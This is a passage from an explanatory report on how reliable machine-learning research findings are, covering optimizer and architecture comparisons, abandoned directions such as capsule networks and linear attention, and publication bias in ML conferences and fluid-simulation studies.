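Mixture-of-experts also held up. In 2021 it reduced the loss to between 1.758 and 1.785, depending on the version, with about the same number of operations as the baseline but three to five times as many parameters. Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, equalised the total number of parameters, the training compute and the amount of data. They trained nearly 200 models with 2 billion parameters and more than 50 with 7 billion. Mixture-of-experts still outperformed dense models, provided that the share of parameters active for each token was within the best range.

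Muon is the newest candidate. For each matrix of weights, it first combines recent gradients into a matrix of proposed changes, M. Usually a few directions dominate M, so an ordinary update moves the weights mostly along them. Muon makes the size of the change about equal in every direction. It gets there by rescaling M and then repeating this step, usually five times:

X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

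with a ≈ 3.44, b ≈ −4.78 and c ≈ 2.03. In each round, a direction of strength s gets the new strength as + bs³ + cs⁵, which brings all but the weakest directions to roughly 1.

These matrix multiplications take time. For a square matrix of width m, each round costs about 3m³ FLOPs, so five rounds cost 15m³. The forward and backward passes cost about 6m² FLOPs per token for the same matrix, or 6m²B for a batch of B tokens. The ratio is

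15m³ / 6m²B = 2.5 m/B

Muon's calculation adds 23% to the computation for a model of width 384 trained on 4,096 tokens per batch, like the larger language model in the test by Akhtar and colleagues. It adds 1% for a model of width 4,096 trained on a million tokens per batch. Muon therefore adds proportionally more computation in the small experiments that most researchers can afford.

Akhtar and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained each model five times with Muon and five times with AdamW, starting each pair from the same initial weights. Muon ended with a lower loss on unseen data in all 20 pairs. At equal training time instead of equal data, Muon still did better on images, but AdamW did better on both language models, by 7% and 3%. Muon's steps took up 56% to 70% of training time, more than the FLOP count implies. Small matrix operations may have left much of the chip idle,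 but the researchers did not measure that. Schaipp's *Optimization Benchmark for Diffusion Models on Dynamical Systems* (2025) tested networks that simulate physical systems. Muon and SOAP reached a lower final loss than AdamW even in the same running time, although their advantage was much smaller than in a comparison by number of steps.

Muon also needs more tuning. In the 2026 AlgoPerf study, Kasimbeg and colleagues scored 100 configurations of several optimizers by how quickly they reached each target. Muon scored higher than NAdamW (1.97 to 1.51) with the best settings for each task, but slightly lower (0.93 to 0.99) with one set of settings for all nine tasks. Two Muon entries in the competition, written with different software, finished sixth and tenth, and most of the gap between them came from their settings.

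The evidence is more favourable at larger scale. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, compared the optimizers at Nvidia on models with 8 billion to 72 billion parameters and up to 3 trillion tokens of text. Muon and SOAP consistently beat AdamW. Their advantage mattered most with very large batches, up to 100 million tokens, where AdamW's results got worse and theirs stayed stable. Companies value large batches because they let more chips work on a run at once.

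Muon also does well in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to particular tasks. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) found that Muon had the higher average score in five of six comparisons on existing models. The same researchers also pre-trained models of 1.2 billion parameters. With the larger amount of text, models that used Muon throughout scored 5 to 9 points higher on four tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge than models that used only AdamW. This conflicts with the finding by Wen and colleagues that Muon did not improve test results at that size, but the two studies used different tests, and the large gains were measured after fine-tuning.

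The adoption of Muon is weaker evidence of its benefits than it may seem. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a project to build open Portuguese language models, chose Muon for its main training run after a short pilot with 25 billion tokens, in which gradients fluctuated less than with AdamW. That is a good reason to expect a smooth run, but it does not show that the final model is better. Overall, the evidence supports the claim that models learn more from a given amount of text with Muon, but not the original claims of a 2× improvement. The benefit in time or money depends on batch size, tuning and good code.

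### What small re-tests can miss

A re-test with a strict threshold against false positives will also reject real gains. Zhao and colleagues counted a change as an improvement only if it gained at least about 0.63 points. Their 3-billion-parameter baseline used about 2.5 times as much compute as the smaller one and scored 1.6 points higher, so 0.63 points is roughly equivalent to a 1.4× increase in compute. An improvement equivalent to 1.2×, the size that Amodei describes as common, would add about 0.3 points and pass the test roughly one time in 14. If laboratories accumulate many improvements of this size, re-tests like this one would reject nearly all of them.

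More runs would solve that problem, but they would not reveal gains that appear only at scale. Gundlach and colleagues measured the Transformer's gain over the LSTM as 7.9× in very weak models and 29× at a loss of 4.4, which their small models could still reach. Anyone who had stopped at the first measurement would have badly underestimated the Transformer. Zhao and colleagues concede that two designs that failed in their test, HyperConnections and attention residuals, might also do better at scale, since their developers reported gains in much larger mixture-of-experts models. The shared code used in the test could also reproduce only part of the HyperConnections design.

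Small tests can also overstate an improvement. HybridNorm worked at 1.2 billion parameters but failed to train at 3 billion, and the speedup from new optimizers shrank as Wen and colleagues enlarged their models. From that trend, they predicted that Muon would end with a slightly higher loss than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. Khona and colleagues found the opposite at 8 billion. One possible reason is that they used larger batches, which favour Muon. Another is that their AdamW may have been less well tuned than the one Wen and colleagues used. A full search for the best settings is impractical at that size, so Khona and colleagues chose learning rates that made the updates of each optimizer equally large.

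Past improvements suggest that small experiments are still a good way to find new ones. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two large open models, and estimated the compute behind the research that introduced each one. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with only eight modern chips. A quarter needed almost no FLOPs because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, which cannot make the model worse.

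Barnett's catalogue has a bias similar to the one in the 2021 Transformer study. Of the 17 innovations he listed for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek developed five itself, and he suspects that companies are more likely to cite their own work. He also counted only the experiments in the published papers, so his figures leave out failed attempts and most later tests of whether an idea works at scale. They show that many lasting improvements began in small experiments, but not how many equally promising small results led to no lasting improvement.

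## What became of the research directions that were abandoned?

Re-tests examine single changes to a recipe that already works, but researchers usually abandon whole lines of research without a comparable test. Some methods did well on small problems but badly on large ones. Others lost their appeal when something simpler worked as well, or when a company tried them in a product and later removed them. Researchers have also abandoned directions that later succeeded.

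### Capsule networks: a failure to scale

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had long wanted them to recognize objects through their parts. Convolutional networks have trouble with objects seen from unfamiliar angles. To address this, *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) replaced single units with small groups of units called capsules, each of which outputs a vector. The vector's length gives the probability that a certain object or part is present, and its direction describes properties such as position, size and slant.

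Each capsule i in one layer predicts the output of each capsule j in the next, and the network works out for every image which predictions agree:

p_ij = W_ij · u_i

c_ij = e^(b_ij) / Σ_k e^(b_ik)

v_j = squash(Σ_i c_ij · p_ij)

b_ij ← b_ij + p_ij · v_j

Here u_i is the output of capsule i, W_ij is a learned matrix, and "squash" shrinks a vector to a length below 1 without changing its direction. Each b_ij starts at zero, so a capsule first divides its output equally among the capsules above it. If capsule i's prediction for capsule j points the same way as the combined result v_j, b_ij rises, and more of i's output goes to j in the next round. Sabour and colleagues recommended three rounds. If the predictions of an eye capsule and a mouth capsule match on where the face must be, the two would together activate the face capsule.

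On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the capsule network misclassified 0.25% of test images, compared with 0.39% for a convolutional baseline with four times as many parameters. On digits with distortions absent from both kinds of network's training data, a capsule network was 79% accurate and a convolutional network 66%. The results were less impressive on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. An ensemble of seven capsule networks had an error rate of 10.6%, about the same as ordinary convolutional networks achieved when researchers first tried them on that set. Sabour and colleagues thought the photographs' varied backgrounds were partly responsible.

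Routing between capsules takes many more weights and much more computation as the number of classes grows. The digit network has 1,152 capsules in its lower layer and ten in its upper layer, and each pair has its own matrix of 128 weights, for a total of about 1.5 million. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the same layer would need about 147 million weights, more than twice as many as all of AlexNet, even with images of the same size. *Fast Dynamic Routing Based on Weighted Kernel Density Estimation* (May 2018) already described the computation needed for routing as the obstacle to tasks of ImageNet's size.

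Later capsule designs changed the routing and used fewer weights, but the best of them reached only 60.07% on ImageNet in 2019, slightly below AlexNet's result from 2012. The leading networks had passed 90% by 2022. In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) tested 121 versions of the 2017 design to find out why. In one version with four layers of 16 capsules, only about six capsules in the fourth layer were still active after training. In the two middle layers, each capsule sent its output to fewer than two different capsules on average, almost regardless of the image, so the network did not build a new tree of parts for each picture as it was supposed to. Mitterreiter and colleagues traced the dead capsules to gradients that became too small to revive them, and concluded that the design most likely cannot scale beyond toy problems.

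Earlier work on capsule networks had also produced negative results. One team found that neither extra layers nor routing improved accuracy. Another found that networks without routing handled distorted images better, although this was supposed to be the strength of capsules.

Hinton had changed his approach by then. In an interview published by the AI news site Synced (2021), he said his group had first trained capsules on labelled images and expected this to be easy. It had since switched to learning without labels and to a variant of the Transformer. Some researchers still saw promise in the original goal. According to *Vanishing Activations* (2023), capsule networks did not scale but still had the best results on small tests with unfamiliar viewpoints.

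### Counting capsule papers

To measure when interest in capsule networks fell, Ridho, Dwi and colleagues (2024), in *Capsule Network Several Years Later*, searched for titles about them in Scopus, a large database of academic publications. They found 170 papers from 2018 to 2023. Their percentages imply 17 papers in 2018, a peak of 50 in 2019 and about seven in 2023, 86% below the peak. Google searches for the term fell by only about half between 2018 and 2023, though Ridho and colleagues do not consider that figure very accurate.

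Researchers were slow to respond to the scaling problem. About 90% of these papers appeared in 2019 or later, after the problem was in print. Many of the most cited ones apply capsules to specialised tasks with modest datasets, such as finding brain tumours in scans or detecting forged videos, where failure on ImageNet matters less. Capsule research has continued. PeerJ's *Citation sources*, a list of papers that cite one journal article, includes papers from 2025 and 2026 that use capsule networks to classify text. *The Convergence of Dynamic Routing between Capsules* (2025) proves mathematically that the routing procedure converges.

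A count like this can date a decline only roughly, because a title search misses papers that describe the method in other words. A search for the phrase "capsule network", for example, would miss "Dynamic Routing Between Capsules". Ridho and colleagues also did not divide by the number of machine-learning papers published each year. That number grew, so the share of researchers working on capsules probably fell by more than 86%.

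The count doesn't explain the decline either. The curve would look the same if researchers had proved that capsules fail, lost interest, or absorbed the idea into other methods under a new name. Ridho and colleagues attribute the decline to the amount of computation capsules need and the lack of pretrained models, but they drew these reasons from reading the papers, not from the count. One topic also can't show whether such a rise and fall is typical. Finding out would require the same search for hundreds of topics, including some that lasted.

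### Architecture search and the random baseline

In neural architecture search, a program tries many network designs and keeps the best. The first methods trained every candidate in full and needed thousands of GPU-days. Later methods, such as ENAS and DARTS, let all candidates share one set of weights, so a search took about as much computation as training a single network.

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested how much the search strategies contributed to the field's results. Their baseline drew designs at random and stopped training the weak ones early. With roughly the same compute as DARTS, it found an image network with 2.85% error on CIFAR-10, compared with the 2.89% ENAS had reported. On a language task, it reached a perplexity of 56.4, compared with 56.3 for ENAS (lower is better). DARTS still did better than random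 search, but by less than its original paper had suggested, because earlier papers had given random search only a handful of trials. When the random candidates also shared weights, random search got the best result of any architecture search on the language task.

They also checked 12 papers on new search methods that leading conferences had accepted since 2018. None provided everything needed to repeat the work exactly, and some included no code.

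These results count against the search strategies more than against automated design itself, since any sensible strategy will do well if people have already filled the list of candidates with good designs. EfficientNet-b0, the very efficient 2019 network in the study by Hernandez and Brown, came partly from an automated search. But the practical case for architecture search weakened. Air Street Press, the publication of an AI investment firm, lists it among several "briefly voguish ideas". Architecture search needed careful human preparation and a lot of computation, and often rediscovered existing designs or changed them only slightly.

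Opinions about which research directions have lasted quickly become outdated. In about 2020, WildML's *Deep Learning ideas that have stood the test of time* gave architecture search an honorary mention and put generative adversarial networks (GANs) on its main list. A GAN consists of a network that produces images and a second network that tries to tell them from real ones. Training the two against each other can produce convincing images but is hard to keep stable. Diffusion models, which use one network trained to remove noise from images, avoid this adversarial training and have since replaced GANs in most image generators.

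### MiniMax's return to full attention

The Transformer's usual "full" attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation. Linear attention instead keeps a running summary of fixed size, and its computation grows only in proportion to the length. The Chinese company MiniMax combined the two in its 2025 language model MiniMax-Text-01, then returned to full attention in every layer of its next main model series, M2.

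Users asked why, and the company published *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* by Haohai Sun, who led M2's pre-training. Sun explains that the mixed design had looked as good as full attention on the standard tests of the time, but at larger scale it was clearly worse at reasoning that combines several pieces of information. MiniMax built new tests for this weakness and improved the model until it seemed to catch up, but could not be sure that those tests would predict real use at a still larger scale. Harder tasks also need far more computation before a difference between two designs stands out from noise, and Sun notes the irony, since linear attention is meant to save computation.

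Sun's other reasons concern software. Linear attention is more sensitive to rounding than full attention, and chips running it spend much of their time waiting for memory. It also did not yet work well with two standard ways of making a finished model faster: storing the results for text that several requests share, and letting a small model draft words for the large one to check. Sun thought all these problems looked solvable, and the post describes efficient attention as something the company was "always working on" (MiniMax, 2025).

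The company published no figures for linear attention. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the technical report that followed in May, has figures only for another method that reduces computation, sliding-window attention, in which some layers attend only to the most recent part of the text. The first three tests in the table were run during pre-training and the last three after fine-tuning.

| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
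|---|---|---|
| Extracting common words from 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Extracting common words from 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translating into English with the help of a supplied text | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| Customer service, retail | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| Customer service, telecoms | 32.5 | 21.0 |

Sliding windows did little harm on short texts but a lot on long ones, which was unacceptable for a model meant to work through long tasks. But MiniMax had converted a model that had already begun training with full attention. According to Sun, the model had learned early on how to look up distant information, and later training could hardly change this. The table therefore shows that this conversion failed, not how a model trained with sliding windows from the start would have done.

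*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, soon reported the opposite result, that a mixture of sliding windows and full attention matched or even beat full attention. The developers credit a learned adjustment called an attention sink, which lets a token attend to almost nothing. Sun had written that MiniMax's problem was unrelated to attention sinks. Both explanations may be right, because the two companies trained different models in different ways.

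Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, points out that the scores after fine-tuning were mixed and that the deployment problems come from current software, not an inherent limit of efficient attention. Such qualifications can get lost when a well-known company reports a failure. Scholak's team was building models with mixed attention, and in *Trouble in LA LA Land* (2025) he wrote that the news made him wonder whether he was about to waste a lot of computation on a dead end. The next day he updated the article to cover Kimi Linear, a rival company's new linear design.

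### The 2026 revival

Within eight months, MiniMax itself returned to attention that takes less computation. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which Sun co-authored, describes the method behind the company's M3 model. Sparse attention keeps the Transformer's usual calculation but applies it to only part of the text. MiniMax's version divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens. For each token, a small added component called the index scores the earlier blocks and picks 16, always including the token's own block. Full attention then runs on at most 2,048 tokens.

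By the formulas in the paper, the cost as a fraction of full attention is

r + 2kB/N

where r is the relative cost of the index, k = 16 is the number of blocks, B = 128 is their size and N is the length of the text. Lai and colleagues give a total saving of 28.4× at about a million tokens. The second term is then about 1/256, so r must be about 1/32. The index still compares every token with every earlier one, only much more cheaply, and the saving can therefore never exceed about 32×, however long the text. In running time, the gain at a million tokens was 14.2× for reading a text and 7.6× for writing the answer.

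Lai and colleagues compared the method with full attention in a 109-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with a budget of 3 trillion tokens, and found that the two performed about equally well. That is a serious test, although M2 was trained on almost ten times as much text. MiniMax had also believed that Text-01 matched full attention until larger experiments showed otherwise.

The revival does not include linear attention. Lai and colleagues chose the sparse approach partly because it could reuse existing software and hardware. MiniMax had dropped linear attention, but the field as a whole had not, and other companies, including Qwen's developers, kept releasing models with less compute-intensive attention in some layers.

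### Directions given up too early

Neural networks are the best-known example of a direction that most researchers wrongly dismissed. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the AlexNet paper by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, was republished in 2017 with a prologue that describes this dismissal. A leading computer vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and collaborators on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Most vision researchers then believed that people had to design such systems by hand. At about the same time, AlexNet won the ImageNet competition with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

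In the 1980s, networks with many layers proved very hard to train, and many researchers concluded that the task was too difficult. Krizhevsky and colleagues argue in the prologue that the networks only lacked labelled data and computing power. AlexNet had 1.2 million labelled photographs and trained for five to six days on two graphics chips. Karpathy's early web agents had also lacked something they needed. The prologue's account comes from the winners of the argument, but the contest results support it.

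Mixture-of-experts is a weaker example of an abandoned direction, because a method can be little used without anyone having judged it a failure. Researchers proposed the idea in 1991, and it became common in large language models only about three decades later. M2, for example, has 229.9 billion parameters and uses 9.8 billion of them for each token. Leaving most of a network idle had less benefit in the 1990s, when networks were small.

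### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) offers a general explanation for such delays. An idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Neural networks are Hooker's main example of an idea held back by unsuitable hardware. Most of the necessary algorithms existed by the late 1980s, but ordinary processors handle one instruction at a time and fetch data through a narrow channel, which makes them slow at the large matrix multiplications that neural networks need. Graphics chips, designed for video games, do many simple calculations at once, and researchers began using them for neural networks in the 2000s. Hooker compares a 2012 system that learned to recognize cats on 16,000 processor cores with one from the following year that did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

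Software had a similar effect. Until the mid-1990s, students of AI learned Lisp and Prolog, two programming languages that suit logical rules and make neural networks awkward to write. Hooker thinks this helped rule-based AI stay popular for so long.

Hooker's modern example is capsule networks. Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google described trying to run them on current chips in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019). Programmers have tuned a small set of standard operations for these chips, and capsule routing is not one of them. According to Colyer's summary of the same name (2019), the fastest solution was to rebuild the routing from standard operations, which meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than necessary. Hooker concludes that specialised chips make it more expensive to try anything unusual.

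Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on other hardware, which makes the theory difficult to test. Her two examples also have other possible explanations. Neural networks also had to wait for large labelled datasets, which better chips could not have supplied. Mitterreiter and colleagues saw capsules die and routing freeze in small networks that ran well enough on existing chips. Faster routing would have produced the same failures sooner, but it might also have let researchers try more variants and find one that worked, so the chips may still have played a part.

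Another objection is that running well on real machines is a merit in itself. Someone with a fixed budget should prefer a method that keeps a chip busy to one that needs fewer operations but leaves the chip waiting for memory. The hardware lottery does harm only if it keeps researchers from methods that would outperform current ones on the right hardware. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025), which mostly accepts Hooker's argument, calls the effect "double-edged" because it can also help by concentrating effort on ideas that can work now, as when deep learning took up graphics chips. It also warns that chips optimised for Transformers could lead researchers to neglect alternatives such as diffusion models for text.

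MiniMax's choices are better evidence for Hooker's argument than capsules are, because the company documented them. Sun gave immature software as a main reason for dropping linear attention, and Lai and colleagues set the block size and the number of blocks to suit the chip. Both accounts show developers ruling out designs partly because they suited the available hardware or software poorly, though neither shows that linear attention would have prevailed on other hardware.

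### Abandoned or refuted

To refute a research direction, someone has to say what it was meant to achieve, test it fairly and explain why other versions would fail too. Mitterreiter and colleagues came closest, since they found a cause of failure and saw its effects in many networks, but their argument covers only the 2017 capsule network design and its close relatives. It does not cover GLOM, a way to build trees of parts without routing, which Hinton proposed in 2021 and no one had implemented when they wrote. Li and Talwalkar refuted a claim about search strategies, which is narrower than the hope that programs would design better networks than people. Sun did not try to refute linear attention.

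Publications seldom distinguish between an idea that is wrong and one that isn't worth pursuing. Air Street Press, for instance, explains that capsules offered too small an advantage to justify the extra work. That is a good reason to abandon them, but the idea could still be right. The detailed explanation came in 2023, when the number of capsule papers per year had already fallen to about seven, so most of the people who left had decided without it.

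An inventor's confidence is also a weak guide to whether an idea will succeed. Hinton co-wrote both the AlexNet paper and the capsule paper. In the capsule paper, he and his colleagues compared capsules to recurrent networks for speech recognition, which had needed years of small improvements before they overtook an established method. The comparison was reasonable in 2017, but any neglected idea can be likened to neural networks before 2012, whether or not it will succeed.

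These cases are also unusually well documented, because capsules had a famous inventor and MiniMax's users demanded an explanation. Sun described the failed sliding-window experiment only because the company had accidentally left the code in its public release and people had asked about it. For a less prominent direction, a researcher may find a dozen promising papers and then no more, with nothing to indicate whether the method failed, required too many resources or went out of fashion.

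## How do publication pressure and secrecy hide failures?

An experiment's failure can go unreported in several ways. The researcher may abandon the experiment, never write it up, or change the test until the method looks successful. Reviewers may reject the paper. The result is publication bias, the tendency for successful results to be published more often than unsuccessful ones. Companies also keep many of their results secret, whether or not the experiments worked.

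### Failures that nobody writes up

Machine-learning experiments are easy to abandon. A researcher who tries a new activation function on a small model can often see within hours that the loss is no lower than the baseline's and stop the run. The only record of the attempt is in the researcher's own files, so nobody knows what share of such attempts ends up in a paper.

One set of social science experiments does have a complete list. Time-sharing Experiments in the Social Sciences runs survey experiments for researchers whose proposals pass a strict review. *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) tracked whether 221 of these experiments were published. According to *Publication bias in social sciences* (2014), a short summary by EASE for science editors, about 60% of the studies with strong results were published, but only 20% of those with null results,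 meaning no clear effect.

Most of the null results never got as far as a reviewer. Researchers left about two thirds of them unwritten, as Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, notes, and they were 60 percentage points more likely to write up a strong result. These rounded figures are enough to estimate how the studies fared once someone had written them up:

null results: 0.20 / 0.33 ≈ 61% published

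strong results: 0.60 / 0.93 ≈ 65% published

The two rates are almost equal, so nearly all of the gap arose when researchers decided whether to write up their results. Journals and reviewers may still be partly to blame. Researchers may have skipped the write-up because they expected a rejection, and the null results they did write up may have been the most interesting ones.

In machine learning the loss at this stage is probably larger. The survey experiments had already passed a review and won places in a competitive programme, so the researchers had a reason to finish. A researcher who tests an idea in an afternoon has much less reason to write a paper about it.

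Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, list the usual reasons for not publishing a negative result. Journals often reject it, writing it up takes time from other work, other researchers seldom cite it, and funders prefer positive results. In machine learning, a negative result also takes more work to establish. One configuration that beats the baseline is enough to support a claim of success, but to show that a method fails, a researcher has to rule out a bad learning rate, an unsuitable task and a mistake in the code. Narang and colleagues made such checks for some of the changes that failed in their re-test.

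Karl and colleagues reply that this objection applies to positive results too, since a small improvement may also come from lucky settings or a convenient choice of data. Their logic is right, but researchers and reviewers are less suspicious of positive results, and few ask whether a method won because of a mistake in the code.

Karl and colleagues also distinguish a new method that fails to beat existing ones from an existing method that does worse than people expected. Researchers publish failures of existing methods more often. In 1994, for example, Bengio and colleagues showed why recurrent networks were hard to train on long sequences, and the LSTM, a type of recurrent network, was a response to that problem. Researchers published critical studies of capsule networks and architecture search because both were already well known. A new method that fails its first test has no reputation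 to correct, so most published failures are of ideas that had once succeeded.

Karl and colleagues argue that people who have to publish regularly choose projects that are unlikely to produce a negative result. A field can therefore report few failures partly because its members take few risks. Readers can't tell from the share of positive papers alone whether researchers are avoiding risky projects or hiding failures.

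### More papers and busier reviewers

Most machine-learning researchers publish at conferences, which accept or reject complete papers after review. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is one of the largest. The table uses the organisers' fact sheets, ICLR (2025) and ICLR (2026). The 2024 figures are calculated from the increases given for 2025.

| Year | Submissions | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Reviewers | Submissions per reviewer |
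|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 7,262 | 2,260 | 31% | 8,950 | 0.81 |
| 2025 | 11,603 | 3,704 | 32% | 18,325 | 0.63 |
| 2026 | 19,525 | 5,357 | 27% | 21,674 | 0.90 |

Submissions grew 2.7-fold in two years. Hiemstra (2026) shared a screenshot of a table by Denny Zhou that lists 55,972 submissions for the 2027 conference, more than in all previous years combined. That number comes from social media, not from the organisers.

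*Submission policies for ICLR 2027* attributes the growth to competition for jobs, which pressures both new and established researchers to produce more papers, and to AI tools, which now make it easy to generate something that looks like a paper. Institutions also use published papers to decide who gets jobs, grants and computing time. Researchers who need a certain number of accepted papers will spend their time on the results most likely to be accepted.

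The number of papers per reviewer fell in 2025, when the number of reviewers more than doubled, then rose by 42% in 2026 as submissions outgrew reviewers again. A heavier load leaves less time per paper, and a table in which the new method has the highest score is one of the quickest things to check. More submissions don't by themselves prove that more failures go unreported, though, since some of the new papers may report negative results.

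ICLR's reviewers judge whether a paper is correct and whether its finding is "new, unexpected, and important". A careful report of a failed idea can easily be correct, but it will rarely seem unexpected, because most new ideas fail. Karl and colleagues add that reviewers fall back on gains in accuracy because these are numbers, while novelty and significance are hard to judge. As more papers with gains appear, researchers become more inclined to submit similar ones, which strengthens the reviewers' habit.

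There is little direct evidence on how machine-learning reviewers treat negative results. The closest evidence comes from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. Its main reviewing platform warns reviewers against "lazy thinking", which means dismissing a paper on a quick rule of thumb instead of analyzing it. Such shortcuts made up 24.3% of the review problems that authors reported at a leading NLP conference in 2023. In *LazyReview: A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews*, Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 500 passages from reviews and had experienced reviewers label them by type of shortcut.

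One shortcut reviewers take is to object that the results are not surprising. In the example for this category, a reviewer says that transfer learning (reusing what a model learned on one task for another) brought no significant improvement and calls this "not surprising", dismissing the result because it is null. The most common shortcut in the collection was to demand extra experiments without a good reason. Negative results are especially vulnerable to this demand, because there is always another setting in which the method might have worked.

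The collection cannot show how often this happens. Its labels describe the reviewer's argument and don't record whether the paper reported a success or a failure. An AI model also picked the passages as likely cases, so they are not a random sample of reviews. The trained labellers agreed only moderately about which shortcut a passage contained. A better test would be to send reviewers two versions of one paper, identical except that the method succeeds in one and fails in the other.

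Karl and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers have rejected some of their papers for lacking competitive results, though they deny that their article is a personal vendetta. NeurIPS, another leading conference, seems to have seen a problem too, since its 2026 rules let authors submit negative results as a type of contribution, according to *ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails* (Voss, 2026).

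ICLR publishes rejected papers under their authors' names, and its retrospective reports that reviewers rejected 8,408 papers in 2026 (ICLR, 2026). This is not a count of failed experiments, because a rejected paper may claim a large improvement based on a flawed test, or may resemble many others. Authors withdrew another 5,042 submissions, but the total does not separate those who found a mistake from those who received poor reviews or decided to submit elsewhere.

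Researchers can also post papers without peer review on arXiv, a free site where most of the field shares its work. The site received a record 40,363 papers in September 2026, almost twice as many as two years earlier. According to IT之家's *AI 灌水稿激增* (2026), a Chinese news report, it responded by limiting each submitter to two papers a month from October 1. Most people can still post a failure or two each year under that limit, so lack of space can explain little of why failures go unreported. Researchers who reach the limit will presumably leave out their failures first. ICLR's new rules could have a similar effect on newcomers. A team without a qualified reviewer among its authors may now submit only one paper, and it has little reason to choose a negative result.

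### Failures rewritten as successes

A researcher whose method loses to the baseline can often find another comparison that it wins. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found many signs of this in research on fluids. Engineers describe the flow of air or water with partial differential equations, which relate changes over space to changes over time. Standard numerical methods solve these equations approximately and take longer to give a more accurate answer. Neural networks might produce an approximate solution faster.

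McGreivy and Hakim searched for every article up to April 2023 that used machine learning to solve such an equation and compared its speed or computing cost with a standard method. Of the 82 articles, 76 (93%) claimed to beat the standard method, four claimed to lose and two had similar or mixed results. They then checked whether each of the 76 winning comparisons gave both methods equal accuracy or equal time and used an efficient standard method. Sixty of the 76 (79%) failed at least one of these tests, and two more were doubtful.

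Comparing methods at different levels of accuracy can make a slower one look much faster. Suppose a standard solver takes 100 seconds to give a very precise answer and one second to give a rough one. A network that gives an equally rough answer in two seconds is 50× faster than the solver's precise run but half as fast as its rough run.

McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method beat the neural network in seven. Two of the ten methods had been reported as up to 1,000× faster; against the stronger baselines, one was 7× faster and the other was 10× slower. A weak baseline therefore doesn't prove that a method is useless. If the rest of the 60 unfair comparisons turned out like these ten, about 18 methods would keep their lead. Adding the 14 that had won fairly gives 32 wins out of 82, or about 39%, instead of 93%. This estimate is rough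 because the ten were mostly well-known articles on simple problems.

Selective reporting also made the winning methods look better. Some articles gave running times for only some equations, or highlighted only the equation on which the method did best. Three compared the method with a strong baseline in the results or appendix but with a weaker one in the abstract, which most readers see first. Statisticians call it outcome reporting bias when researchers choose what to report after seeing the results. Checking only whether a study was published will miss this bias, because the study appears in print without the failure.

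McGreivy and Hakim found a way to detect unreported failures. Physics-informed neural networks, a popular method that trains a network to satisfy the equation being solved, are much slower than standard solvers on ordinary problems, as people in the field know. McGreivy and Hakim drew a random sample of 60 articles that used the method on fluid equations. If researchers reported speed regardless of the result, these articles should mention it about as often as the 76 articles that claimed to outperform standard solvers.

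| Articles | Abstract compares speed or cost | Comparison anywhere in the article |
|---|---|---|
| 76 that claimed to beat standard methods | 61 (80%) | all |
| 60 using a method known to be slower | 5 (8%) | 7 (12%) |

The contrast also weakens the 93% figure as a measure of success. The review included only articles that compared speed or cost, and it excluded physics-informed networks altogether. If a solver did worse and its inventors left out the timings, their article was not among the 82. The figure shows what researchers claim when they choose to make the comparison, not how often the methods succeed or what share of failures goes unpublished.

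In a separate random sample, 232 abstracts mentioned experimental results. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both positive and negative results, and none mentioned only negative ones. McGreivy and Hakim call this an unusually high share of positive results compared with other sciences. Lee cites Fanelli's survey of more than 4,600 papers from many disciplines, in which the share of positive results passed 80% after 1999 and peaked at 88.6% in 2005. Choosing hypotheses well could also produce high shares, but it probably doesn't explain all of the difference. In psychology, 96% of ordinary papers had positive results, compared with 44% of papers that journals had agreed to publish before anyone knew the outcome.

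Lee reports that the fluid study concluded that researchers almost never publish when machine learning loses. McGreivy and Hakim more carefully wrote that they had evidence, but not proof, that biased reporting suppresses negative results, and that it was unclear whether their findings extend to other areas of physics. Language-model research has at least one advantage, because many teams use the same public tests and anyone can rerun a released model. But Wen and colleagues found weak AdamW baselines, so the problem is not confined to fluids.

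### What the missing failures do to the successes

Publication bias also makes the published successes less reliable. Suppose researchers test 1,000 new ideas, of which 50 really help. Their tests detect 80% of the useful ideas but wrongly pass 5% of the useless ones. If only the ideas that pass are published, about 40 useful ideas and 48 useless ones will appear in print.

| | Ideas | Pass and appear in print | Fail and stay hidden |
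|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas that help | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Ideas that do not help | 950 | 47.5 | 902.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 87.5 | 912.5 |

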